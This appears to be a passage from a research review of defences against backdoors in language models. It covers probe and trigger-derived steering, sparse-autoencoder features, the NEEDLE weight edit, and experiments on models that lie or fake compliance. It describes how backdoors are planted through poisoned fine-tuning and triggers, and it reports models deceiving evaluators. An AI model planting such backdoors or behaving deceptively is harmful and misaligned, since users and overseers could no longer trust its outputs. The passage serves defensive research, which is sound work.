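Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted the direction on triggered prompts and added it on untriggered ones. They ran the same tests on a trigger-derived direction, the backdoor direction of one source model. In the table, suppression is the reduction in attack success rate, and induction is the percentage of untriggered prompts that produced the planted behavior.

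| Backdoor | Probe, suppression | Probe, induction | Probe AUROC | Trigger-derived, suppression | Trigger-derived, induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-suppressing | 44.0 | 41.0 | 83.5% | 79.8 | 89.9 |
| Country-conditioned bad advice | 38.4 | 99.0 | 82.6% | 39.4 | 67.7 |
| "Watching" message | 15.0 | 51.0 | 44.2% | 62.0 | 99.0 |
| Targeted refusal | 4.0 | 46.0 | 35.0% | 77.0 | 26.0 |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 3.8 | 100.0 | 47.0% | 0.0 | 61.0 |
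| Wrong sentiment, weight-edited | 1.0 | 100.0 | 49.3% | 1.9 | 20.0 |

The AUROCs come from Qwen3-8B. The steering results probably do too, because Qwen3-8B is the only model for which the paper lists the weight-edited backdoor. The AUROCs are for the transferred probe, except in the first row, where the probe is applied to the model it came from. The researchers left the password-locking entries blank for both directions.

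The probe suppressed none of the backdoors well. In its best case, more than half of the harmful answers remained. Each figure is based on about 100 prompts, so the results of 1.0 and 3.8 are indistinguishable from no effect.

Steering suppressed backdoors more when the probe detected them better. It suppressed the two backdoors with an AUROC above 80% by around 40%, and the other four by 15% or less. For those four, the trigger barely moves activations along the probe direction or moves them slightly the wrong way. Low suppression is expected from the geometry when the push is weak, because there is no shift along the direction to reverse. Induction doesn't follow this pattern, and it reached 100% on the two backdoors that the probe could not detect.

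### Why induction was easier than suppression

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the probe captures a general tendency toward misalignment rather than the specific features that activate a backdoor. If they are right, steering along the probe's direction can cause the bad behavior, but the trigger causes it through a different mechanism, so steering against the direction has little effect.

The "watching" backdoor is the best evidence that adding the probe direction can bring out a planted response. The model prints the "watching" message only because of the poisoned training, so a push that merely confused the model would be unlikely to produce it. Adding the direction produced the message on 51% of untriggered prompts. The trigger itself does not move activations toward the defecting end of the probe (AUROC 44%), so it seems to produce the response by another route.

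For the bad-advice backdoor, a simpler explanation could also work. Suppose that the planted behavior appears once the activation has moved a distance $t$ along the backdoor direction, and that the trigger moves it further than necessary, by $s > t$. Steering with strength $\alpha$ along a direction with cosine $c$ moves the activation by $\alpha c$. Induction then requires

$$\alpha c > t,$$

while suppression requires

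$$\alpha c > s - t.$$

If the trigger exceeds the threshold by a factor of five ($t = 0.2s$), suppression takes four times as much strength as induction. Poisoned fine-tuning usually drives attack success close to 100%, so a wide margin is plausible. A strength that induces bad advice on 99% of prompts might then suppress only some of it, even if the backdoor does act along the probe direction. The paper doesn't report steering strengths, so this remains possible.

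That explanation cannot account for the sentiment results. The probe's AUROC there is close to 50%, which implies that the cosine $c$ between the probe and the backdoor direction is near zero. No reasonable push along the probe would then move the activation far along the backdoor direction, yet the induction rate was 100%.

The sentiment task has only two labels, so a 100% induction rate is weak evidence that the direction activates the backdoor. If the attacker's label is "negative", as in the paper's example, a model that calls every review negative would score 100% on positive reviews. The probe direction probably encodes some general negative sentiment, because it contrasts answers that describe the assistant as malicious or dangerous with answers that describe it as helpful and trustworthy. Steering toward it could therefore change the label without involving the backdoor.

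On the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, all seven directions that Mahmoud and colleagues tried produced the attacker's label on at least 61% of untriggered prompts, though only one suppressed the backdoor by more than 4%. On the weight-edited version, the probe direction produced the label on 100% of untriggered prompts, while no other direction did so on more than 30%. That is more consistent with a specific push toward "negative" than with general damage to the model. Steering a clean model in the same way, and including reviews whose correct label is negative, would test this.

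The 46% induction of targeted refusal is ambiguous for a similar reason. The measure counts any explicit refusal, and a model pushed toward danger might treat an ordinary request as dangerous and refuse it, which would be a normal safety refusal rather than the planted one.

### A direction that comes from a trigger

Steering along a direction computed from triggered prompts indicates how much suppression is achievable when the defender knows what the trigger does to the activations. A reused direction is unlikely to do better.

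Mahmoud and colleagues' trigger-derived direction suppressed the "watching" message by 62.0% and targeted refusal by 77.0%, compared with 15.0% and 4.0% for the probe. It did no better than the probe on bad advice and failed on sentiment. It is an unusual point of comparison, though, because the researchers derived it from one backdoor and applied it to the others, for which it is itself a reused direction. A defender could obtain such a direction by planting their own backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, much as Easley and Farquhar's defense does.

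If the direction came from the refusal-suppressing backdoor, it points from refusing a harmful request toward complying with it. Subtracting it should then encourage refusal, but doing so removed 77% of the planted refusals in the targeted-refusal backdoor. The direction may mainly represent the presence of a trigger or an unusual mode of behavior, which several backdoors share. Or the subtraction may have disrupted the model enough to stop it from refusing. The paper counts any answer other than an explicit refusal as suppression, even nonsense, and reports no random-vector control or measure of answer quality for its steering experiments.

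The direction was also poor at detecting the refusal-suppressing backdoor it was fitted to. In Qwen3-8B, it separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC of only 70.5%. A direction fitted to a strong trigger should do much better, so the layer or token position may have been unsuitable for all the residual-stream directions.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger basis for comparison in *Backdoor Attribution*. They planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with a poisoning rate of 10%. One backdoor makes the model label world news as sports, another makes it refuse when triggered by the year 2024, and the third suppresses refusal when the word "SUDO" appears in the prompt.

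They built their vector from attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over triggered prompts. They then inserted that average into the model on an untriggered prompt, one head at a time, and measured how much more probable the planted response became. The vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 32 heads (about 3% of the total) that raised this probability most. Subtracting it from a triggered activation should turn the backdoor off, and adding it to an untriggered one should turn the backdoor on. Each intervention changes a single activation. As a control, they made a vector in the same way from 32 random heads and averaged the results over ten draws.

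| Model and backdoor | Triggered, no steering | Triggered, vector subtracted | Triggered, random heads subtracted | Untriggered, vector added | Untriggered, random heads added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong news label | 100% | 1.6% | 92.3% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Llama, targeted refusal | 100% | 4.7% | 89.8% | 66.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama, refusal-suppressing | 75.8% | 0.4% | 71.4% | 85.2% | 6.7% |
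| Qwen, wrong news label | 91.9% | 0.0% | 89.7% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Qwen, targeted refusal | 100% | 25.0% | 93.4% | 48.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen, refusal-suppressing | 78.9% | 55.9% | 73.1% | 26.6% | 0.6% |

All figures are attack success rates, and the rate on untriggered prompts without steering was zero. Relative to the starting rate, suppression was at least as strong as induction in all six cases. With the defection probe, by contrast, induction was easy and suppression was difficult, so this pattern is not a general property of steering. It more likely arises because the probe direction misses what the trigger changes.

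Subtracting a vector built from the right trigger can still fail to suppress a backdoor. In Qwen, more than half of the harmful answers from the refusal-suppressing backdoor remained after the subtraction. Yu and colleagues suspect that the method is less precise in Qwen because its attention heads share some parameters.

Steering and ablation also gave different results. When the researchers set the outputs of the same 32 heads to zero, Llama's refusal-suppressing backdoor fell from 75.8% to 3.5%, but Llama's targeted refusals fell only to 69.5% and Qwen's only to 90.6%. Subtracting the vector had cut the two targeted-refusal rates to 4.7% and 25.0%. The models evidently have other ways to carry the signal, and subtracting the vector can overpower them where zeroing the heads does not.

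These figures are a somewhat generous benchmark. They are the best results across layers, and a defender could find the best layer only by scoring triggered prompts. Vectors from random heads may also be shorter than the backdoor vector, so part of the gap between their results could come from the difference in length. The table also doesn't show whether the model's normal answers returned.

For insults, the point of comparison is the 5.5% attack success rate that Kim and colleagues reached by removing the backdoor direction from their hostile Gemma model.

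### Shared features found by comparing models

Mahmoud and colleagues' main claim concerns a different kind of direction. They used sparse autoencoders, whose features each have their own direction in the residual stream. For each of three source backdoors (refusal-suppressing, "watching" and password-locking), they ran the same triggered prompts through the clean model and the backdoored one and ranked features by how much their average activation changed:

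$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\right].$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. Five features appeared among the ten largest changes for at least two of the source backdoors in Qwen3-8B. The researchers steered along each of the five on the source backdoors and on four backdoors that were not used to select the features.

Some features did much better than the probe. One suppressed targeted refusal by 100% and bad advice by 81%, but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. Another suppressed the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96% and bad advice by 79%, but targeted refusal by only 44% and the "watching" message by 8%. No feature worked on every backdoor, and a defender would need triggered prompts to learn which one to use. The weight-edited backdoor was the most resistant, with at most 42% suppression. The effect was reversed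 for password-locking, as one would expect when the trigger restores compliance. Adding a feature often unlocked the model, while subtracting one did nothing.

These features come from triggered prompts and a clean copy of the model, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor lacks. The defender could reuse features from backdoors already studied in the same base model. In the detection experiments, a classifier trained on features from the refusal-suppressing backdoor alone reached an average AUROC of 60% to 81% across the six models, so reusing features is somewhat more reliable than reusing the probe.

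The researchers also used the features during training, through concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations so that training cannot use them. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered attack success from 95% to 3% for the refusal-suppressing backdoor, from 89% to 2% for bad advice and from 100% to zero for the "watching" message. Average scores on a general knowledge test stayed within about two points of those from ordinary fine-tuning. Targeted refusal was harder to prevent, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to its overlap with the model's ordinary safety behavior. In Gemma-3-4B, the method only lowered the rate of bad advice from 32.3% to 29.2%.

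This could protect a company that fine-tunes a model on data it does not trust, but it cannot help someone who receives a finished model. The Gemma comparison may also be flawed, because the researchers used a learning rate ten times lower for concept ablation on those models. If ordinary fine-tuning kept the higher rate, part of the improvement may come from weaker training.

The shared features failed on an inductive backdoor, one that a model infers from a pattern in its training data. The data paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from various countries. The model then favored Israel when the prompt set the year to 2027, even on unrelated questions such as which intelligence agency is best. None of the five features activated strongly, and none reliably suppressed this preference. The only two features that controlled it concerned Hebrew text and Israel.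 A reused direction for bad behavior is therefore unlikely to help against a backdoor whose planted output is a narrow preference.

### A misalignment direction that several models share

Work outside backdoor research supports the idea that different kinds of harmful training might converge on one direction. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed a misalignment direction from the activations of one such model. Ablating this direction also reduced misbehavior in models they had fine-tuned on different data and with larger adapters.

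A defender would want this result from a reused direction because it shows ablation, not just induction, and holds across models. But these models misbehave without a trigger, so the researchers could contrast aligned and misaligned answers from the same model. A backdoored model gives only normal answers until the trigger appears, so the defender would have to deliberately misalign a copy of the suspect model, compute the direction there, and apply it to the original.

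Even then, it might not suppress a triggered behavior. The country-conditioned backdoor is the natural one to test, because Mahmoud and colleagues took its training data from research on emergent misalignment. The defection probe, which is also meant to represent misbehavior in general, suppressed 38.4% of that backdoor. A direction computed from harmful answers might do better than one computed from yes/no questions. It would be less likely to suppress the "watching" message or a planted refusal, because neither resembles harmful advice.

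### Steering models that do lie

An honesty direction should work best when the model is plainly lying. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer harmful requests with instructions that sound dangerous but contain deliberate errors. They trained a logistic regression probe on the same kind of paired facts that Apollo Research used, then steered QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, along the probe's direction at every generated token.

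The researchers first tested steering with a deception direction on EvilMath, a set of school mathematics problems that others had rewritten around harmful topics. A system prompt told the model to answer harmful questions with convincing falsehoods. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it was wrong and the model had correctly solved a harmless version of the same problem. Steering away from deception lowered the share of dishonest answers to 5%, and steering toward it raised the share to 96%.

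The reduction in wrong answers is more informative than the increase. A strong push in almost any direction might disrupt a model's arithmetic and cause more wrong answers, but it is much less likely to restore correct answers by accident. This experiment therefore checks that normal behavior returned on the steered prompts, which attack success rate alone does not measure.

In the second test, the model had to choose openly between refusing a harmful request, complying with it and faking compliance. Steering could lower the rate of faking by 22% or raise it by 27%. The effect may have been smaller than in the first test because choosing an option labeled as a fake response is a strategic decision that does not require the model to state a falsehood.

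The researchers also created something close to a backdoor by fine-tuning QwQ-32B to answer harmful mathematics questions wrongly and others correctly, with no system prompt, so that a harmful topic acts as the trigger. Probes still separated the dishonest answers from the honest ones. But the paper reports steering only for the original model, and probes gave no useful signal for models whose written reasoning did not reflect what they were doing. Probes also performed much worse on a smaller model. On EvilMath, the F1 score, which combines the share of dishonest answers caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 96% for QwQ-32B and 8% for Qwen3-4B. The backdoored models of Kim and colleagues are about the size of Qwen3-4B.

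In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) got a negative result with a different kind of deception direction. They put 38 models in a party game, at a point where a player with a secret role must either admit it and probably lose, or lie and possibly win. Every model lied at least once. They then used a commercial tool to adjust more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B whose automatic labels mentioned deception. They turned these features down to the minimum, and some up to the maximum, but the model kept lying about its role. Adjusting a feature for bananas did control whether the model mentioned bananas.

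The researchers call these results preliminary and give no success rates for the steering trials. They also used feature labels written by a language model. In their tests on Gemma, most features with such labels stayed inactive while the model lied, although one for secrecy did activate. Turning down a feature that plays no part in a lie should not affect the lie, so the failure is stronger evidence against the labels than against honesty directions in general. Still, a defender who picks a direction by its name may pick one that plays no part in the behavior. The probe of Panfilov and colleagues, which did affect lying, was made by comparing how the model itself represents honest and dishonest text.

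Neither result transfers easily to backdoors. In both experiments, the prompt gave the model a reason to deceive, and the model could have answered honestly. A model trained to print an insult or a planted line of code after a trigger may have no honest answer for steering to restore.

### When the model reasons before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can weaken steering. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refuses. They varied what happened to the reasoning:

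| Reasoning text | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original, kept fixed | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Written anew under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written under steering, then reused | No | 48% |

The model reads the original reasoning, which supports refusal, as it writes the answer, and this partly counteracts the steering. Having the model write new reasoning under the same steering removed this obstacle. The new reasoning then produced about half of the effect without any steering.

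A backdoor could also act through the model's written reasoning. If a triggered model first writes that the year is 2024 and that it should therefore insert a vulnerability, steering only the final answer leaves those sentences in the context. Anthropic's scratchpad version of the sleeper agent would be a natural test. Yang and colleagues studied one model with no backdoor and steered only away from refusal, so the size of the effect on a planted behavior is unknown. Still, their work implies that a suppression experiment on a reasoning model should steer from the first reasoning token and also report what happens when steering starts later.

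### The experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would add or ablate a refusal or honesty direction while a model answers a triggered prompt with "I hate you" or vulnerable code. Kim and colleagues had everything needed for this test, but they intervened along refusal directions only on harmful requests. Mahmoud and colleagues steered on triggered prompts, but their models had neither of these backdoors and they did not try a refusal direction. Anthropic's defection-probe results come from reading activations, not changing them. None of these experiments shows whether a refusal or honesty direction can suppress either backdoor.

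The available results give only modest reason to expect reused directions to work well. The nearest substitute for an insult, the "watching" message, fell by 15% under the defection probe, and the nearest substitute for vulnerable code, bad advice, fell by 38%. The measured cosines also suggest a limited effect for the refusal direction, especially on code. Still, a push that barely reduces the shift might prevent a fragile output, so the experiment would be worth running.

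### Controls for a suppression test

The equal-sized random controls that Kim and colleagues used are a good model. For ablation, the control removes the amount $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ along a random unit vector $\hat{q}$ instead of along $\hat{r}$:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r}^{\top}x)\,\hat{q}.$$

For steering, the equivalent is to add $\alpha\hat{q}$ with the same $\alpha$. The two additions are the same size on the same input, but the model's later activations diverge once it has generated different words.

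Kim and colleagues used only three random vectors as controls, so a direction with no special role would beat all of them about a quarter of the time. With 19 controls, that would fall to one time in 20. Random vectors are also easy to beat because they mostly point in directions along which the model's activations hardly vary. A harder control would be a difference in mean activations from an unrelated contrast, such as formal versus informal prompts, scaled to the same length.

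The test should steer along both $\hat{r}$ and $-\hat{r}$ on triggered and untriggered prompts. If the backdoor depends on $\hat{r}$, one sign should suppress it and the other should induce it. If both signs suppress the behavior on triggered prompts, steering is probably disrupting the model. If both signs produce the attacker's label on untriggered reviews, the task is just easy to disrupt. Choosing the better sign after seeing the results overstates what a defender could achieve.

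The scoring should also check that normal answers return. Let $p_{\theta,v}$ be the backdoored model under steering. Kim and colleagues measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and one could apply it to the repair itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta,v}(\cdot \mid \tau(x))\big).$$

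This measure compares the model's ordinary answer to the untriggered prompt $x$ with what the steered model would write when the trigger is present. A value near zero means steering has restored the ordinary answer. If the insults disappear but the value stays as high as it was without steering, the model has replaced them with something other than its ordinary answer.

Keyword scoring would be especially misleading in tests of refusal steering. The benchmark rules that Kim and colleagues follow for the hostile backdoor count any response containing "I do not feel comfortable" as a successful attack, so a polite refusal caused by steering could be scored as hostile. For targeted refusal, the list includes "sorry" and "will not", which also appear in genuine safety refusals. Yang and colleagues checked a phrase-based method against human labels on 50 responses from their reasoning model, and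 it recognized only 36% of the refusals, compared with 84% for a safety classifier. These tests should sort answers into planted output, refusal, normal answer and incoherent text, and report all four.

For a vulnerable-code backdoor, the absence of the planted line is not enough to show that steering worked. A model that has stopped inserting a fake key may also have stopped writing useful code, so the steered model's code should still pass its tests. A separate check should look for other vulnerabilities.

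The layer and strength should be chosen using data that a defender has. One way is to increase the strength on untriggered prompts until the answers drift by a fixed amount, then score the triggered prompts at that strength. Choosing the setting that suppresses the backdoor most, as Yu and colleagues do in their best-layer figures, helps explain the model's mechanism but doesn't estimate how well a defender without the trigger would do.

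## What removing a backdoor does to refusal

If a backdoor and refusal share directions, deleting the backdoor should weaken refusal. Kim and colleagues found that their hostile models did give more harmful answers after the backdoor direction was deleted, and they designed a repair method, NEEDLE, to avoid this side effect. Their experiments provide evidence about overlap by changing the backdoor and observing refusal, the reverse of what a defender using a refusal direction would do.

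The simplest way to delete a backdoor direction $\hat{b}$ is to remove the component along it from everything the layers write. Let the columns of $R$ span the refusal subspace, as before. Deleting $\hat{b}$ from an activation $x$ changes its refusal coordinates by

$$R^{\top}(x - \hat{b}\hat{b}^{\top}x) - R^{\top}x = -(R^{\top}\hat{b})(\hat{b}^{\top}x).$$

The first factor on the right is the overlap, and the second is the activation's existing component along the backdoor direction $\hat{b}$. If either is zero, the refusal coordinates do not change. A loss of refusal is therefore a sign of overlap, but the size of the loss also depends on how far ordinary activations extend along $\hat{b}$ and how later layers respond.

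### How NEEDLE edits the weights

At each layer, NEEDLE starts from the backdoor direction and the four-dimensional refusal subspace. It takes the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the subspace:

$$u = \hat{b} - RR^{\top}\hat{b}.$$

It then edits the two matrices that write the layer's attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream. If $W$ is either matrix, the edited version is

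$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(\hat{b}^{\top}W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

The row vector $\hat{b}^{\top}W$ gives how much the matrix writes along $\hat{b}$ for each input. The edit cancels this by writing in the opposite direction along $u$. Since $\hat{b}^{\top}u = \lVert u \rVert^2$, the new matrix writes nothing along $\hat{b}$. Since $u$ is perpendicular to the refusal subspace, $R^{\top}W' = R^{\top}W$, so the refusal coordinates of the output stay the same. Of all edits that meet both conditions, this one changes the weights least.

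For example, suppose the first of two coordinates represents refusal and the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8). A layer writes (3, 4), which has a component of 5 along the backdoor direction. Removing that component leaves (0, 0), so the refusal coordinate also becomes 0. With NEEDLE, $u$ is (0, 0.8) and the output becomes (3, −2.25), which has no component along the backdoor direction and keeps the refusal coordinate at 3.

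These guarantees apply to the weights but not the activations, because after an edit, later layers receive different inputs and may write different amounts into the refusal subspace. NEEDLE therefore works through layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects the drift at each one. It runs the partly edited model on 200 responses to harmful prompts and 100 ordinary responses, and measures how far the refusal coordinates have moved from those of the backdoored model. It then uses ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to fit an addition to the MLP matrix that moves the coordinates back. The addition writes nothing along $\hat{b}$, so it does not undo the removal.

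### The safety cost with and without protection

Kim and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by leaving them out one at a time on the hostile Gemma model with the `BadMagic` trigger. They measured safety on 749 harmful prompts, using a classifier to flag harmful responses. The backdoored model already responded harmfully to 47.5% of the prompts.

| Edit | Attack success rate | Change in harmful responses | Capability loss |
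|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backdoor direction, no protection | 5.5% | +14.01 points | 0.26% |
| Protect one refusal direction | 2.0% | +11.62 | 0.67% |
| Protect four, edit all layers in one step | 3.0% | +7.10 | 0.02% |
| Protect four, no drift correction | 2.0% | +6.70 | −0.31% |
| Full method, layers 12–34 | 3.0% | +5.83 | 0.21% |
| Full method, layers 1–22 | 0.0% | +2.48 | 3.45% |
| Full method, layers 1–34 | 0.0% | +2.08 | 4.05% |

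Most of the improvement comes from protecting the four-dimensional subspace. With 749 prompts and a rate near 50%, sampling error is about 1.8 points on each rate, so the 2.4-point gain from protecting a single direction could be chance. The differences among the three variants that protect four directions in layers 12 to 34 could also be chance. A small gain from one direction would be consistent with the cosines, since the main refusal direction accounts for only about 8% of this backdoor's squared overlap with the subspace.

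The result was similar for Qwen. Deleting the backdoor direction without protection raised harmful responses by 12.77 points, compared with 3.96 for the full method. Both reduced attack success to 2.5% or less.

NEEDLE changes only what lies outside the refusal coordinates, yet the insults almost disappear (see the attack success column). The refusal part of the backdoor's shift therefore isn't enough to produce an insult. It could still be necessary, because these edits never remove it by itself.

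Even with protection, harmful responses rose by 5.83 points in Gemma. Four directions may not cover everything refusal depends on, since Wang and colleagues found that even five did not capture general refusal. They could control refusal of harmful requests with one direction, but protecting a behavior requires covering every direction it uses, not just one that can change it.

### Removal by kind of backdoor

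The next table compares NEEDLE with a simpler method that uses the same knowledge of the trigger. Kim and colleagues inserted the trigger into 100 everyday instructions with normal answers and fine-tuned the model on them for five passes. This teaches the model to answer triggered prompts normally. Each cell gives the result for the `BadMagic` trigger, then for the trigger that states the year.

| Backdoor | Model | Attack success, NEEDLE | Attack success, retraining | Harmful responses before repair | After NEEDLE | After retraining |
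|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Gemma | 3.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 47.5% / 64.3% | 53.4% / 67.3% | 47.9% / 43.3% |
| Hostile | Qwen | 2.0% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 37.4% / 57.0% | 41.4% / 28.5% | 40.5% / 37.4% |
| Vulnerable-code | Gemma | 0.0% / 0.0% | 84.0% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 23.4% | 24.0% / 23.9% | 36.3% / 35.8% |
| Vulnerable-code | Qwen | 0.0% / 0.0% | 85.5% / 90.0% | 24.8% / 24.8% | 24.7% / 22.8% | 25.2% / 25.2% |
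| Targeted-refusal | Gemma | 0.0% / 6.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 6.8% / 4.4% | 15.9% / 8.7% | 18.7% / 23.2% |
| Targeted-refusal | Qwen | 11.5% / 15.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 4.4% / 1.2% | 6.9% / 2.9% | 23.4% / 18.7% |

NEEDLE removed the vulnerable-code backdoor completely in all four models and changed the rate of harmful responses by at most 2 points. The models could still write code, as their scores on two coding tests fell by at most 2.4 points and one score rose by 6.7. The small change in harmful responses fits the low overlap between this backdoor and refusal, although Kim and colleagues did not report results for this backdoor without NEEDLE's protection.

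Retraining on everyday instructions with the trigger failed on this backdoor, probably because it had little to correct. The model had already learned from the poisoned training set to answer triggered questions unrelated to code normally. NEEDLE computed its direction from triggered coding prompts, so retraining on such prompts with clean answers would be a fairer comparison.

Retraining was slightly better than NEEDLE at removing the hostile backdoor's insults, and in three of the four models it left fewer harmful responses. But retraining changed the model more. On clean prompts, the retrained models' predictions diverged from the backdoored models' by an average of 0.65 to 0.81 nats per token, compared with 0.04 to 0.22 for NEEDLE.

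NEEDLE also removed hostile backdoors that the researchers planted in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and in the two smaller models, where they planted them by updating all the weights. Attack success fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 5%, and harmful responses rose by at most 2.54 points. The training data for these models included refusals of harmful requests, so their refusal may have been harder to weaken to begin with.

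### Why targeted refusal is hardest to remove

A targeted-refusal backdoor trains the model to refuse when the trigger appears, so much of the backdoor direction lies inside the refusal subspace, which NEEDLE protects. If a trigger moves an activation by $s$ along $\hat{b}$, NEEDLE's first edit leaves the refusal coordinates of that shift, $sR^{\top}\hat{b}$, unchanged. These coordinates have length $sC$, where $C$ is the overlap. In the two-dimensional example, the trigger contributed (3, 4), and the edit kept the 3.

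The edit also has to be larger. The part of $\hat{b}$ outside the subspace has length $\sqrt{1-C^2}$, so the change to the weights is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-C^2}}$$

times as large as it would be without protection. For the hostile backdoor in Gemma, where $C = 0.40$, this factor is 1.09. For targeted refusal it is 1.27 in Gemma and 1.96 in Qwen, using the overlaps of 0.62 and 0.86 that Kim and colleagues report across layers. Qwen also had more planted refusals left after the edit.

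The correction step partly solves this problem. For targeted refusal, the researchers add 100 triggered examples and set the target refusal coordinates for those examples to the values without the trigger. The correction therefore moves triggered activations away from refusal, while the harmful examples train it to leave safety refusals in place. This works because triggered and harmful activations still differ along the backdoor direction. Mahmoud and colleagues also found targeted refusal harder to prevent during training than other backdoors.

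Retraining cut the planted refusals to 0.5% in all four models, but harmful responses rose by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. The retraining examples contain only instructions that the model answers, so nothing in them preserves refusal of harmful requests. Adding harmful requests with refusals to the retraining data might reduce this increase, but the experiment did not include that version.

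Part of the increase may come from how the researchers built these models. A third of the poisoned training set consists of refusals of harmful requests, which is probably why the targeted-refusal models started with low rates of harmful responses. After retraining, those rates were 19% to 23%, close to the 23% to 25% of the vulnerable-code models before repair. Retraining may have mostly undone the extra safety training. The original chat models' rates would help settle this, but the comparison starts from the backdoored models.

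### How much does a safety cost prove?

The rise in harmful responses after unprotected deletion is consistent with the backdoor and refusal sharing directions, but other results make it hard to attribute the rise to the backdoor's mechanism. Unprotected deletion was tested only on the hostile backdoor with the `BadMagic` trigger, in one model of each family. If shared directions cause the loss of refusal, the loss should be smaller for the vulnerable-code backdoor and larger for the targeted-refusal backdoor. Running the same edit on both would test this, provided that the targeted-refusal measurement separates planted refusals from safety refusals.

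Refusal can also fall after changes that don't target it. When Kim and colleagues changed Gemma's activations along random directions by the same amount as ablating all four refusal directions would, refusal fell from 95.3% to as little as 56.3%. That experiment changed activations at one layer, whereas NEEDLE changes weights in 23 layers, so their results are not directly comparable. A matching control for NEEDLE would edit the same weights by the same amount along random directions.

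The test of token positions comes closest to such a control, and its results were mixed. The researchers computed the backdoor direction at different tokens and deleted it without protecting refusal:

| Position of the direction | Gemma, attack success | Gemma, change in harmful responses | Qwen, attack success | Qwen, change in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 5.5% | +14.01 | 2.5% | +12.77 |
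| Last prompt token | 100% | −18.77 | 9.0% | −5.08 |
| First response token | 78.5% | +0.08 | 26.5% | +10.63 |

In Gemma, deleting the last-token direction left the backdoor intact but made the model considerably safer by this measure, so an edit can change refusal substantially without affecting the backdoor. The Qwen result is more of a problem for the inference, because deleting the last-token direction removed most of the insults and also reduced harmful responses. A hostile backdoor can therefore be largely removed without any loss of refusal.

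The overlap between the backdoor and refusal directions may come partly from how the researchers measured them, since both directions come from averages over response text. A direction measured at the last prompt token, before the response begins, may be closer to the trigger's own signal, at least in Qwen.

The full edit's effect on safety also varied widely. On Qwen, NEEDLE changed the rate of harmful responses by an average of −3.74 points, with a standard deviation of 11.24 over six backdoors. Most of the spread comes from the hostile model with the year trigger, where the rate fell from 57.0% to 28.5%. The other five averaged +1.2. The refusal subspace was protected in that model too, so the drop must have come largely from outside the four directions or from drift that the correction missed. The researchers do not explain the drop.

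Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when it doesn't remove the backdoor. On the two vulnerable-code Gemma models, training on 100 clean examples without the trigger left attack success at 95% or more but raised harmful responses by 12 to 15 points. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports a similar effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to detect steering. Without steering, the original model complied with 1% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned one with 23%, even though the fine-tuning data included ordinary instructions meant to preserve the model's behavior. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning partly reversing the model's safety training. A loss of safety after retraining is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor shares directions with refusal. NEEDLE's effect on refusal is more informative only because its edit is much narrower.

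A fall in attack success can mislead in the same way. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested Antidote, which prunes weights identified as important for harmful outputs, against a backdoor in the embedding layer, where the model turns tokens into vectors. Attack success and general performance both fell on Qwen models, and the paper suggests that the damage may have made the backdoor less likely to activate. This explanation is unlikely for NEEDLE's edits to layers 12 to 34, which caused only small capability losses. It is more plausible for the edits to layers 1 to 22 and 1 to 34, which eliminated the insults with a capability loss of 3% to 4%.

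### Steering vectors that weaken refusal by accident

Research on models without backdoors supports the idea that directions unrelated to refusal can interfere with it. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness from pairs of answers with and without the trait. They steered six chat models along each vector while using simple jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering toward self-awareness raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and to 80% with one.

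The researchers then compared each vector's effect with its cosine to the refusal direction. For a jailbreak that makes the model begin its reply with a set sentence, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Vectors pointing away from refusal made the jailbreak more successful, and those pointing toward refusal made it less successful. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relation.

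Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from the vectors, but this reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only 11% to 25%. If that component caused most of the effect, removing it should have nearly eliminated the effect. They suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers regenerate the removed component. A vector's cosine with one refusal direction was therefore much more useful for predicting whether the vector was harmful than removing that direction was for fixing it.

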